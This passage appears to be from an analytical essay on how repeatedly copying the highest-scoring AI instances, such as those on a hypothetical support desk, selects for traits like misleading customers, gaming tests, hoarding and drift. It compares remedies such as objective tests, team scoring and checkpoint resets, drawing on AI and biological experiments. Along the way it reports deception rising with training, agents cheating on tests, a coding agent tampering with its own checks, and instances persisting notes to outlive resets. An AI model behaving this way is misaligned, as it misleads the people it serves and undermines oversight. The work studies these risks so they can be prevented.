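| Qwen, sales | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, sales | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

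The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both rose for each model. With these included, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was the accuracy of Llama's social media posts, which improved along with their popularity.

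Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. People responded to the trained models' writing much as the simulated audience had. In a separate test of Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The corresponding election figures come from different models. The link between deception and success also looks weaker in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each extra one had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would account for only 0.16 of the 5.93 points gained. The same calculation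 for Qwen's posts gives about 1.6 of 7.51. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the added approval came from something else, and some of the deception may have come with livelier writing.

El and Zou trained models and did not copy instances. Their first method selects among messages rather than instances, and one model learns from all the winning messages. The experiment makes it more plausible that misleading customers would raise an instance's weekly score on the support desk, but it doesn't test this, or whether copies of that instance would keep misleading customers.

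### Objective tests as a remedy

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. If nobody's opinion affects how many descendants a program has, fooling people gives it no advantage. On the support desk, the company could check whether the router came back online or the refund reached the account, instead of counting customers' ratings.

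Automated tests have flaws too. *CoT Monitoring* describes reward hacking by a frontier reasoning model in coding environments, where objective scoring should be easiest. Most of Vaid's agents cheated on a programming test after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, with no human judge involved. The curt instance that drove away customers with hard problems would do well even on a perfectly accurate count of problems solved. Digital organisms have behaved differently when they were being tested, and a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with the checks on its own work.

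Harris concedes this point, and claims only that objective criteria could remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators in particular. That would be a real gain, but its size depends on what the test misses. In the earlier worked example, each round of copying on customers' marks raised skill by 1.17 points and influence on the grader by 0.29. Suppose an automated test is immune to influence but covers fewer problems, so that luck has a variance of 3 instead of 1. Influence then stays the same, but skill rises by only 0.88 points per round, about a quarter less than before.

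Now suppose that instances also differ in how well they exploit flaws in the test, with a variance of 0.25. Skill then rises by 0.85 per round and exploitation by 0.21. Instances get better at gaming the test instead of at misleading customers. This may still be an improvement, because engineers can repair a test once and rerun it on every instance, while customers remain persuadable. But an automated test will keep passing an exploit until someone notices, and a person reading the same case might have spotted it the first time. Much of the desk's work also has no objective test. For example, a program can check whether a refund arrived more easily than whether an instance gave a worried customer sound advice.

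Since neither kind of evaluator is reliable by itself, one option is to keep improving the evaluation while selection runs. Eicher simulated this too, comparing each change with a fixed test. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs did not significantly raise test scores, and it lowered the good that models did by 0.060. Making the evaluator better at telling good from harmful cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Combining both changes with a supply of new beliefs worked best. It cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised the good done by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are needed.

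A company that improves its checks may see its instances' average score fall even as they become more honest. If managers judge the checks by that average, they will be tempted to go back to the old ones.

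## Traits that rise alongside the chosen one, and harm to other instances

Better checks change which traits raise an instance's score. But selection also shifts traits that have no effect on the score, because copying an instance copies everything in its folder. Breeders call such a shift a correlated response, and an extension of the breeder's equation gives its size:

*CR* = *S* × *C*/*V*.

Here *S* is the winners' lead in score, *V* is the variance of the score, and *C* is the covariance between the inherited part of the score and the inherited part of the other trait. If the other trait is the score itself, *C*/*V* is the heritability, and the formula reduces to the breeder's equation.

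Suppose the instances on the support desk also differ in boldness, or how readily they change a customer's account without asking first. Boldness doesn't affect the score, but bolder instances tend to be more skilled, with a correlation of 0.6. If both traits have a variance of 1, *C* is 0.6. With the earlier figures of 2.63 for *S* and 2.25 for *V*, average boldness rises by 0.70 in one round, so the average copy is bolder than 76% of the original instances. The average copy reached only the 72nd percentile for influence on the grader, even though that trait does raise scores. If the correlation were −0.6, average boldness would fall by 0.70.

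Such a correlation can arise in two ways. One note may produce both traits, as when advice to fix things immediately speeds up repairs but also leads to unauthorised changes. Or two unrelated notes may sit in the same successful folder and spread together. If the company deleted the note behind the unwanted trait, repairs would slow in the first case but not in the second.

### A market that charged for words

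*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlated response in language-model agents. Each population had 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same problem involving five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and each replacement received a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit per token of output and nothing for mistakes.

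Fining mistakes raised accuracy from 37% to 94%. Charging for tokens cut output from 309 tokens per answer to 160 and accuracy from 37% to 10%, even though right and wrong answers earned the same. The agents that kept the most money were the ones that wrote least and skipped their working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never saw the payment rule, so none of them could have planned the change.

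Rewriting the instructions might have altered accuracy by itself. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but the rewriting clearly didn't cause the collapse. They had picked two traits already known to be linked, since language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps. An operator would often not know in advance which traits are linked.

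### Belyaev's foxes

In the best-known animal case, it is also hard to separate the effects of selection from those of other causes. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone, and Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the breeders chose about the tamest 10% in each generation. *The domestication of the larynx* gives the standard account, in which tail wagging, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations, though nobody had selected for them. Later foxes also had shorter legs and snouts, lower stress hormone levels and less seasonal mating.

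Some of these traits may be older than the experiment. The founding foxes came from fur farms and had Canadian ancestry. *Fear and Foxes* traces part of it to Prince Edward Island, where breeders already had foxes with beautiful fur that would reproduce in captivity. *Being a Dog* describes the stock as selected for docility over more than 50 generations before Belyaev began. If a few founders already carried genes for white spots, a small breeding programme could have made spots common by chance.

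The wider idea of a "domestication syndrome", a set of changes that tameness brings in any species, is also in dispute. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals show only some of the features and that dogs have the full set. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause. The evidence for hormonal changes looks stronger than the evidence for floppy ears. When researchers repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats, they reported changes in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry that they had not selected for.

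An operator who finds an odd habit after ten rounds of copying would face the same uncertainty. Keeping the first week's folders would show whether the habit was there from the start, and a few unselected instances would show whether it spreads without selection.

### Hens that harm their cage-mates

Hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death, so a hen's egg output depends partly on its neighbours. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Each cage held the daughters of one rooster, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a whole.

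Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that gain came from hens living longer. Average survival doubled from 169 to 348 days, while the laying rate rose by just under a third.

A later test compared three lines in 12-bird cages, all with untrimmed beaks. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report 58-week mortality of 20% for the group-selected line, 54% for the unselected control and 89% for a commercial line. Breeders had selected the commercial line for another 20 years on the output of hens kept alone, and in single cages it laid the most eggs. Pecking can't have helped those hens get selected, because they had no neighbours to peck. The harm seems to have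 been a correlated response to that selection, though 20 years of commercial breeding could have changed the line in other ways.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* gives a cleaner comparison, using two lines of quail that breeders selected for body weight. Selecting only on genes for a bird's own weight did not raise weight, and it increased mortality. Selecting on the bird's effect on its cage-mates as well raised weight steadily. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) varied only which birds shared a cage. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection when cage-mates were half-siblings and by 0.13 grams when they were unrelated.

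Selecting animals by group doesn't necessarily make them gentler in general. In a companion article to Muir's, Craig and Muir (1996) found that group-selected hens fought less in their home cages, but males of the same line were more aggressive than control males in contests between pairs.

### Counting an individual's effect on others

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the arithmetic behind these results. In a group of *n*, an individual's total inherited contribution is

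*T* = *A*D + (*n* − 1)*A*S,

where *A*D is its effect on its own performance and *A*S is its effect on each of the others. If group members are unrelated, selecting the best individuals improves the population only if

Var(*A*D) + (*n* − 1) Cov(*A*D, *A*S) > 0.

When traits that help an individual tend to harm its neighbours, the covariance between the two effects is negative, and it counts once for each neighbour, so it matters more in large groups. In the quail, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel estimated the variance at 24.6 and the covariance at −1.2. With 16 birds to a cage, each bird had 15 neighbours, so the sum is 24.6 − (15 × 1.2), or 6.6. Harm to neighbours therefore cancelled almost three-quarters of the variance that individual selection could have used.

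The sum can also be negative. For crossbred hens, Ellen and colleagues predict that individual selection among unrelated cage-mates would shorten average survival by 8.1 days per generation, at a standard strength of selection. Among full sisters, it would lengthen survival by the same amount, because a hen with harmful genes tends to have cage-mates that carry them too. In a group of clones, selecting the best individuals always moves the average in the intended direction.

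### Hoarding on the support desk

Suppose the company divides its 1,000 instances into 100 teams of ten. The members of each team share a queue and can read each other's notes. Some instances are hoarders, which take the easy tickets and withhold useful notes. Each hoarder adds 2 points to its own score and takes 0.5 from each of its nine teammates, so it changes the team's total by 2 − 4.5, or −2.5 points.

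A two-level form of the Price equation splits selection on hoarding into two parts. For teams of equal size and exact copying, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E[Covₖ(*w*, *z*)].

*Z*ₖ is the share of hoarders in team *k*, and *W*ₖ is the average relative fitness of its members. The first term is selection between teams. The second is the covariance of fitness and hoarding inside each team, averaged over all teams.

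Let 10% of the instances be hoarders at first, spread at random, and let each point above the desk's average score add 0.1 to the number of copies an instance leaves. Inside a mixed team, a hoarder beats its teammates by 2.5 points, because it gains 2 and escapes the half-point that its own hoarding costs everyone else. But each hoarder lowers its team's average by 0.25. One round of copying then changes the share of hoarders as follows, in percentage points:

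| Scoring and teams | Within teams | Between teams | Hoarders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores, mixed teams | +2.03 | −0.23 | 11.8% |
| Team scores, mixed teams | 0 | −0.23 | 9.8% |
| Either score, teams of identical copies | 0 | −2.25 | 7.8% |

Under individual scoring, hoarders make up more than half of the desk after 12 rounds, and by then the average score has fallen by about a point. The company would be copying its highest scorers every week and getting worse results. If every instance hoarded, each would score 2.5 points less than if none did.

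Team scoring makes hoarders rarer instead of more common, but slowly. If the company reshuffles the teams every week, 12 rounds reduce hoarders from 10% to about 7.6%, because randomly mixed teams differ little in how many hoarders they have. Making each team from copies of one instance, the software version of caging sisters together, works ten times faster and lets the company keep its individual scores. An instance can still learn to hoard midweek and outscore its nine teammates, but if the company makes a team entirely from its copies, they will lower each other's scores the following week.

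Teams of copies could still harm other teams, for example by passing them difficult customers. As with Craig and Muir's males, good behaviour within the group does not guarantee good behaviour towards outsiders.

### What team scoring costs

A team score gives less information about each member. In the earlier worked example, copying the top tenth of instances raised skill by 1.17 points. Copying the top tenth of 100 mixed teams would raise it by only about 0.37, because the averages of ten random instances vary much less than individual scores. Teams made up of ten copies of one instance would do better, gaining about 1.5 points, because averaging their scores reduces the effect of luck. But the desk would start with 100 different folders instead of 1,000 and have ten left after one round. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel warn of a similar problem in livestock, where choosing whole families leads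 to inbreeding and limits later gains.

They suggest a compromise that ranks individuals but gives some weight to the group. In their quail, putting 20% of the weight on the group would have come close to the best possible result. On the support desk, the company could add a fraction *g* of each teammate's score to an instance's own. Hoarding then changes an instance's total by 2 − 4.5*g*, so it no longer raises the total once *g* exceeds 0.44. To set that figure, the company would have to know roughly how much harm hoarding does.

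Free riding is the other problem with pure team scoring, because an idle instance leaves as many copies as the teammate that does its work. If idling lowers the team's results, selection between teams removes idle instances as slowly as it removes hoarders. Idling may even spread if each instance's computing use counts against it. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes this incentive in a team of software agents, where one agent can cut back on its reasoning and still share in the team's success.

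An idle member isn't always a free rider, though. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) studies teams of agents that rewrite their own practices. One team adopted a rule that the planner should also write the code, dropped the developer within two rounds of changes, and did better.

The choice of team score matters too. *s³* (2026) trains groups of agents on whether at least one member reaches the right answer, with a penalty of up to a quarter for the tokens they use. It rejects a sum of individual scores because larger teams would score higher just because of their size, and an average because it would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

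Agents can respond to a team reward without any selection, but the response varies by model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varied how much of the reward depended on the team. Raising the team's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 in pairs from 11% to 78%. Fable also sought more information as the weight rose, but its teams did not succeed at any weight.

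### Language models under individual and group selection

The closest parallel to Muir's hens is a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues on evolving prompts. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that individual selection made the prompts collapse into selfish play, while group selection kept them cooperative. No comparable experiment has yet used agents that learn on the job and pass on what they learned, so the prediction for a support desk has not been tested with such agents.

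Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for social dilemmas, telling them sometimes to be selfish and sometimes to serve the group. In one game, players could put a unit into a pot, which was doubled and shared equally. A simulated population of 512 users then tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In groups of 64, 11% of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the population achieved 4% of the possible welfare. In groups of four, 40% of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the population achieved 65% of the possible welfare.

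Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the difference, since a group of four is more likely than a larger one to consist entirely of cooperators, who then do very well. But players in small groups also lost less by cooperating, because a player gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64.

Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in a game in which six players must jointly contribute 120 units or risk losing their savings. The player who contributes least keeps the most, whether or not the group reaches the target. The researchers calculated which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with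 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 with random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. Comparing an instance only with its own teammates therefore seems especially risky, and the company would do better to rank instances across the whole desk.

Individual selection doesn't always favour selfishness. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a bias towards cooperation survived individual selection among 12 strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation also lasted through 100 generations of evolving prompts among 50 GPT-4o agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, though its stability depended on who played whom. Players in a repeated game can respond to a selfish move in kind, which reduces the benefit of selfishness.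 Instances with regular teammates could retaliate by refusing to share notes with an instance known to hoard its own, but they would lose that option if the company reshuffled the teams every week.

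## What returning every instance to a common checkpoint does

When a team consists of copies of one instance, a hoarder can exploit only other copies of that instance. Most animal bodies have a similar protection because they grow from a single fertilised egg, so nearly all their cells carry the same genes. Biologists use the term "bottleneck" for a stage at which a whole new generation starts from one unit.

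*Testing the coordination hypothesis* (Jahan, Scott and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation for why bodies start this way. Within a living body, a mutant cell can gain by taking more than its share from its neighbours. But if the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body has it, and there are no cooperative neighbours left to exploit. A body made entirely of selfish cells will usually lose in competition with other bodies, so a harmful variant can benefit for only one lifetime.

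In 2002, the biologists Wolpert and Szathmáry proposed another reason, that cells can build a complicated body only if they all follow the same rules. Jahan and colleagues tested this by mixing ten strains of social amoeba with 30 lines that had evolved from them without ever forming a body. The mixtures moved towards light as well as unmixed groups did and made more spores than expected, but fewer of their cells both travelled and became spores, so the evidence for this second explanation is mixed. Instances on a support desk could have a similar problem if they developed different ways of taking notes and misread each other's notes.

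### Cancer as selection within one lifetime

A bottleneck doesn't prevent selection inside a body. Body cells mutate, divide at different rates and pass their mutations to their daughter cells, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives cancer as an example. A mutation makes some cells keep dividing despite signals to stop, and their descendants spread and harm the body.

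A tumour can keep adapting for as long as the body lives, but it normally dies with the body, and the next generation starts from an egg outside the tumour. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, mention two other defences. Policing mechanisms hold back cancerous mutations, and most animals set aside their future egg and sperm cells early in development, which gives selfish mutants less chance of being passed on.

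A few cancers have escaped this limit. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another. These tumours have outlived their original hosts and continue to evolve as separate lineages. On a support desk, a habit could similarly survive a restart if an instance wrote it into a shared file that the company didn't clear. Regular restarts would favour such habits by repeatedly wiping out the others.

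### Amoebae that evolved among strangers

Social amoebae (*Dictyostelium discoideum*) usually live alone in the soil. When food runs out, they gather into a body, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that holds up the rest as spores. An amoeba can cheat by contributing less than its share to the stalk. Because the body forms from cells that happen to be nearby, researchers can control how closely related its cells are.

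Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues did this in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011). They started 24 lines from one strain. In each of 31 rounds, they thoroughly mixed about a million spores before letting them grow, so any new mutant would mostly have neighbours without its mutation. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) summarise the outcome after about 290 generations in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. In 19 of the 24 lines, the evolved amoebae cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line, and 69% in the worst line, could no longer form a fruiting body (the stalk with its spores) on their own. When researchers mixed such clones with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the clones' share increased.

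Walker and colleagues also ran a parallel experiment in which the amoebae had no chance to form a body. Clones that couldn't fruit hardly increased there, so their success in the original experiment probably came from cheating rather than, for example, eating bacteria faster.

The other half of the 2011 study estimated how often such cheats arise. The researchers repeatedly moved one randomly chosen amoeba to a new plate, so selection had little chance to remove harmful mutations. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that none of 90 lines lost the ability to fruit in almost a thousand generations. From this, the researchers calculated that the descendants of one amoeba could divide for at least 100 generations before cheating became a problem. They had also found that none of more than 2,000 wild clones depended on cheating.

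That estimate is indirect, because no closely related population evolved under the same conditions as the mixed one. Bastiaans and colleagues made the direct comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. They used eight lines whose colonies could fuse with their neighbours and eight from a mutant that couldn't. After 31 rounds, average spore production in the fusing lines had fallen to about a third of the ancestor's, but it hadn't changed significantly in the others.

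Every colony in both groups grew from a single-celled spore, but in the fusing lines, material from different spores soon mixed. Similarly, starting each instance from a single folder would give little protection if the folders differed and the instances then pooled their notes. A common checkpoint is stricter because every instance starts from the same state.

But low relatedness doesn't always lead to collapse. After 41 rounds, cooperators survived alongside cheats in seven of the eight fusing lines. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) found in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* that relatedness affected which wild amoeba strains did best, though cheating didn't account for the difference.

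### Bacterial mats with and without cheats

What evolves also depends on what passes through the bottleneck. Some *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria make a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of a liquid, where oxygen is plentiful. Mutants that make no glue save the resources needed to make it and still get the oxygen, but if they become too common, the mat collapses.

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) compared two ways for such mats to reproduce. In both, they started each generation from a single glue-making type, grew it for six days and eliminated any line whose mat had failed. In the cheat-embracing cycle, they then carried over only the cheats, which had three days to produce glue-makers again by mutation. In the cheat-purging cycle, they carried over only glue-makers.

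In a first trial of the cheat-embracing cycle, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation. The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 groups of eight and replaced each failed line with a copy of a surviving one from the same group. This allowed selection between lines, and every group still had living lines after ten generations.

Lines in both cycles became better at producing new mats. Under the cheat-purging cycle, mats also contained more cells, and the better performance of individual cells explained all of the lines' improvement. These lines were less likely than their ancestors to produce cheats. Under the cheat-embracing cycle, mats contained fewer cells, but the lines switched more reliably between glue-makers and cheats. In the fittest line, mutations had turned one gene into a kind of on-off switch.

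Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the lines' fitness had become "decoupled" from that of their cells. Three of the four later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which rejects this idea. It points out that the experiment measured the fitness of lines over a full generation but that of cells over only part of one, and argues that the two cannot diverge when measured over the same period. The change in how the bacteria lived is not in dispute. Both cycles put every generation through a bottleneck, but they favoured different traits because different cells got through.

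### What a reset removes from the support desk

Suppose the company ends all 1,000 instances and restarts the desk from the original checkpoint with empty folders. The instances are identical again, so copying one in place of another changes nothing. Whatever earlier rounds of copying built up is also gone, because it existed only in the folders. Selection starts over as the instances begin to learn different things.

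In the worked example, each round of copying raises average influence on the grader by 0.29 points and skill by 1.17, as long as each week's learning restores the variation that copying removes. The totals just before a reset would then be:

| Time since last reset | Gain in influence | Gain in skill from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 13 weeks | 3.8 | 15 |
| 26 weeks | 7.6 | 30 |
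| 52 weeks | 15 | 61 |

The full-year figures are not a realistic forecast, because a gain of 15 points is about 30 times the original standard deviation in influence, and the instances would probably run out of ways to sway customers long before that. If learning added only 0.1 a week to the inherited variance, in the same proportions as before, influence would rise by about 6 points in a year. If it added none after the first week, the gain would stop at about 0.7, with 0.6 of that in the first three rounds. Resets therefore prevent the most change when instances keep learning new and different things.

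The gain in skill is about four times the gain in influence in every row, so resetting doesn't improve the balance between them. Resetting also discards the skill that instances gain from experience, without selection. If experience adds three points of skill a week to every instance, a reset after four weeks removes about 16.7 points of skill along with 1.2 points of influence.

Whether periodic resets are worthwhile depends on how harm grows with influence. Leaving aside ordinary learning, suppose a point of skill is worth one unit to the company. If harm is proportional to influence, resets don't help, because every round of copying brings a net gain when a point of influence does less than four units of harm, and the company shouldn't copy at all when it does more. But if harm equals the square of influence, the net benefit of copying peaks after about seven rounds and turns negative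 after 14, and resetting every 11 weeks gives the best average result. The case for resets is therefore strongest when a little influence is tolerable but a lot would be disastrous.

Some effects survive a reset. Customers driven away by curt instances don't return when the company empties its folders, so the new instances start with an easier queue. Habits that most instances pick up in their first few days will also come back within a few days after the reset.

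A reset makes the company's safety tests relevant again. Pacchiardi and colleagues represent a learning system's behaviour as a path that starts from its profile at release. Restoring the original checkpoint returns the system to the start of that path, the point at which the company tested it. How long the results remain informative depends on how quickly the instances change.

### The original checkpoint or a new one

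A company may prefer to build a new checkpoint from its best instances and restart the whole desk from it. This is also a bottleneck, because every instance starts out the same, but it doesn't remove the traits that selection has favoured. If the company does this every four weeks and the new checkpoint has the average traits of the latest copies, influence rises by 1.2 points per cycle. After 13 cycles, it is up by 15 points, the same as if the company had never reset the instances.

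Using the single highest scorer as the common checkpoint is riskier. In the worked example, the top scorer among 1,000 instances beats the average by about 4.9 points, of which 2.2 come from skill and 0.54 from influence. Every instance then gets nearly twice as much extra influence as in an ordinary round of copying. Chance also matters more. If 50 of the 1,000 instances have a habit that doesn't affect scores, there is a 5% chance that it spreads to the whole desk. Otherwise it disappears.

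Animal reproduction resembles returning to the rebuilt checkpoint in that an egg carries mutations accumulated over many generations. Returning to the original checkpoint is more like founding every generation from the same frozen cell, which would make evolution start over each time.

A rebuilt checkpoint can still expose traits that benefit an instance at other instances' expense. If the company happened to choose a hoarder, every instance on the desk would hoard and all their scores would fall. The company could see the drop and go back to an older checkpoint. Influence on customers wouldn't show up this way, because every instance's score goes up if they all mislead customers.

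The drop matters only if the company has something else to choose. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, lines persisted once survivors could replace the ones that failed. In another experiment, described by Rainey, red and green bacteria shared 60 wells. When the researchers chose at random which wells would reproduce, the faster-growing green cells took over. When they chose the 30 wells closest to an even mix, both colours survived through 35 cycles. A company could similarly run several separate desks and start the next generation from the one with the best independently checked results. A trait that raised scores inside a desk but harmed the desk's results would then make that desk less likely to be chosen.

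*SoftModel* (2026) describes a working design for a neural network that separates reset, rollback and commit. A reset discards the current session, a rollback returns to an earlier version, and a commit makes a new version official if it passes checks. The design trains each candidate from scratch on its own accumulated data. This makes versions reproducible, but each new candidate would relearn any bad lesson in the data.

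### Limits on drift and other partial measures

Companies could also try to keep some of what instances learn, for example by resetting their memory but not their weights. On a desk where instances learn only by writing notes, this is a full reset. If the instances also train adapters, the reset leaves those adapters unchanged.

Restoring the weights but keeping the notes can leave faults in the notes uncorrected. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites evidence that agents get worse over time even with frozen weights, for example because they compress or revise their memories badly. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends recording rollbacks of stored information separately from rollbacks of model checkpoints, and tracing each harmful decision to the memory, tool output or update that preceded it.

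*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another option, which is to compare an agent's working memory at regular intervals with an unchangeable record of past events. This could correct a note that repeated summarising has distorted, but it probably wouldn't remove a misleading sales trick that the instance had recorded accurately.

A limit on drift restricts how far learning can move an instance from its starting point. For example, the company could shrink every adapter by a quarter after each round of copying. If traits shrank in proportion and learning kept renewing the variation, influence would level off at about 1.2 points just before each shrink step, the same peak as with a reset every four weeks. Skill gained from copying would level off at about 4.7. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that a limit on drift can stop the build-up without a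 full restart.

The reset has to apply to every instance. If the company replaced only a quarter of the desk with fresh instances each week, most of the new ones would score too low to reach the top 100, and the company would remove them at the next ranking.

Researchers have also built limits into learning itself. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that update their own weights without changing the compressed file the developer released, and proves that training cannot move the weights outside a fixed set of values. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that restricting destructive changes substantially reduced the loss of earlier abilities in agents' workflows, skills, models and memories. Neither result guarantees a limit on influence over customers, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and an agent can keep all its abilities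 while becoming less honest.

The company could also retest instances before copying them. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this kind of control for robots that learn from experience. The developer updates the model offline, tests it on old and new tasks and on safety limits, and releases it only if it meets thresholds set in advance. On the support desk, testing each of the 100 winners every week would take 5,200 tests a year, while testing a new checkpoint every four weeks would take 13.

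Fewer tests would be cheaper and would give selection fewer chances to favour habits that the tests miss. But if tests run only every four weeks, a harmful habit can affect customers for up to a month before a test can catch it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* anticipates a version of this approach in which companies keep the agents that learn most freely in-house and regularly release tested snapshots. It warns that testing agents with months of memories will be expensive and that realistic memories will be hard to fake. For agents whose weights change, it suggests training them a little towards the intended character each day before they go back to work. This would counteract drift but could preserve skills. Selection would still favour any undesirable habits that the training failed to remove.

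### Shulman's saved minds

In 2010, Shulman proposed resets as a way to keep copied minds trustworthy. An operator would save one emulation and test copies of it exhaustively, including in staged situations. Since every copy starts with the same motives, the results would apply to all of them at first. The operator would delete each working copy after a limited time, before experience could change its values, and replace it with a new copy of the saved emulation.

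Shulman also expected resets to raise productivity. An operator could save an emulation regularly, find the state in which it works best, and start a copy from that state for each short job. The operator would delete each copy when its job was done, before it could get tired or bored. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

Resetting Shulman's emulation differs from resetting the support desk to its original checkpoint, because the saved emulation already has the skills it needs. If the job requires new knowledge, Shulman's operator saves another state after the emulation has learned it. The earlier tests of the emulation's motives may no longer apply to this rebuilt checkpoint. The same is true when an operator builds the next generation from the best performers. To combine the two proposals safely, the operator would have to test each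 new template as thoroughly as the first.

Resets also preserve any faults in the saved state, so a flaw in a support desk's checkpoint would return with every reset. Shulman warned that a government could staff its army and police with copies whose loyalty never changed, which might help it enforce a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian regime.

Emulations that cared about their own survival might try to escape deletion, so Shulman expected competition to favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to die for shared aims. Current AI instances may not care about survival, but one could still save notes outside its own folder because this helps it finish long tasks. Some of what it has learned would then survive the reset.

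### Why operators would be reluctant to reset

The most obvious drawback is that instances lose skills they have learned since the checkpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, adds that a fixed system isn't necessarily safer. As the world changes, its performance keeps getting worse or people have to step in, and both carry risks. For example, an instance reset in June to a January checkpoint might give dangerous advice about a router recalled between those months.

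Customers would notice resets too. The instance that knew about their broken router last week would ask them to explain the problem again. A company that resets its instances could lose business to one that doesn't, especially if customers can recognise skill more easily than undue influence. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts similar pressure among AI developers. If agents that can change without limit prove much more capable, and open-source developers release them, other companies may follow even if they would prefer tighter limits.

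Some incentives, however, favor returning to a common checkpoint. *In-Cell Learning* treats the loss of certification, not computing time, as the main drawback of learning after release, because safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one particular version of a model. A company whose customers require such reviews may find it cheaper to return to an approved checkpoint than to repeat the reviews.

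Companies might also lose less in a reset by keeping facts, such as order histories, product recalls and records of past repairs, in a separate database and discarding the methods that instances had written down as advice for themselves. Sorting the notes would sometimes be hard. A note that a customer "calms down when promised a refund" records a fact about the customer, but the next instance could also use it to get a good rating.

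## What evolving computer programs have produced and whether novelty continues

Resets limit how much selection can build up on a support desk. If the company never resets its instances, the outcome depends on whether they keep producing new variations for selection to act on. Researchers have studied a version of this question since about 1990 by letting computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of these programs quickly evolved tricks that nobody had written into them, but most of these systems eventually stopped producing anything very new.

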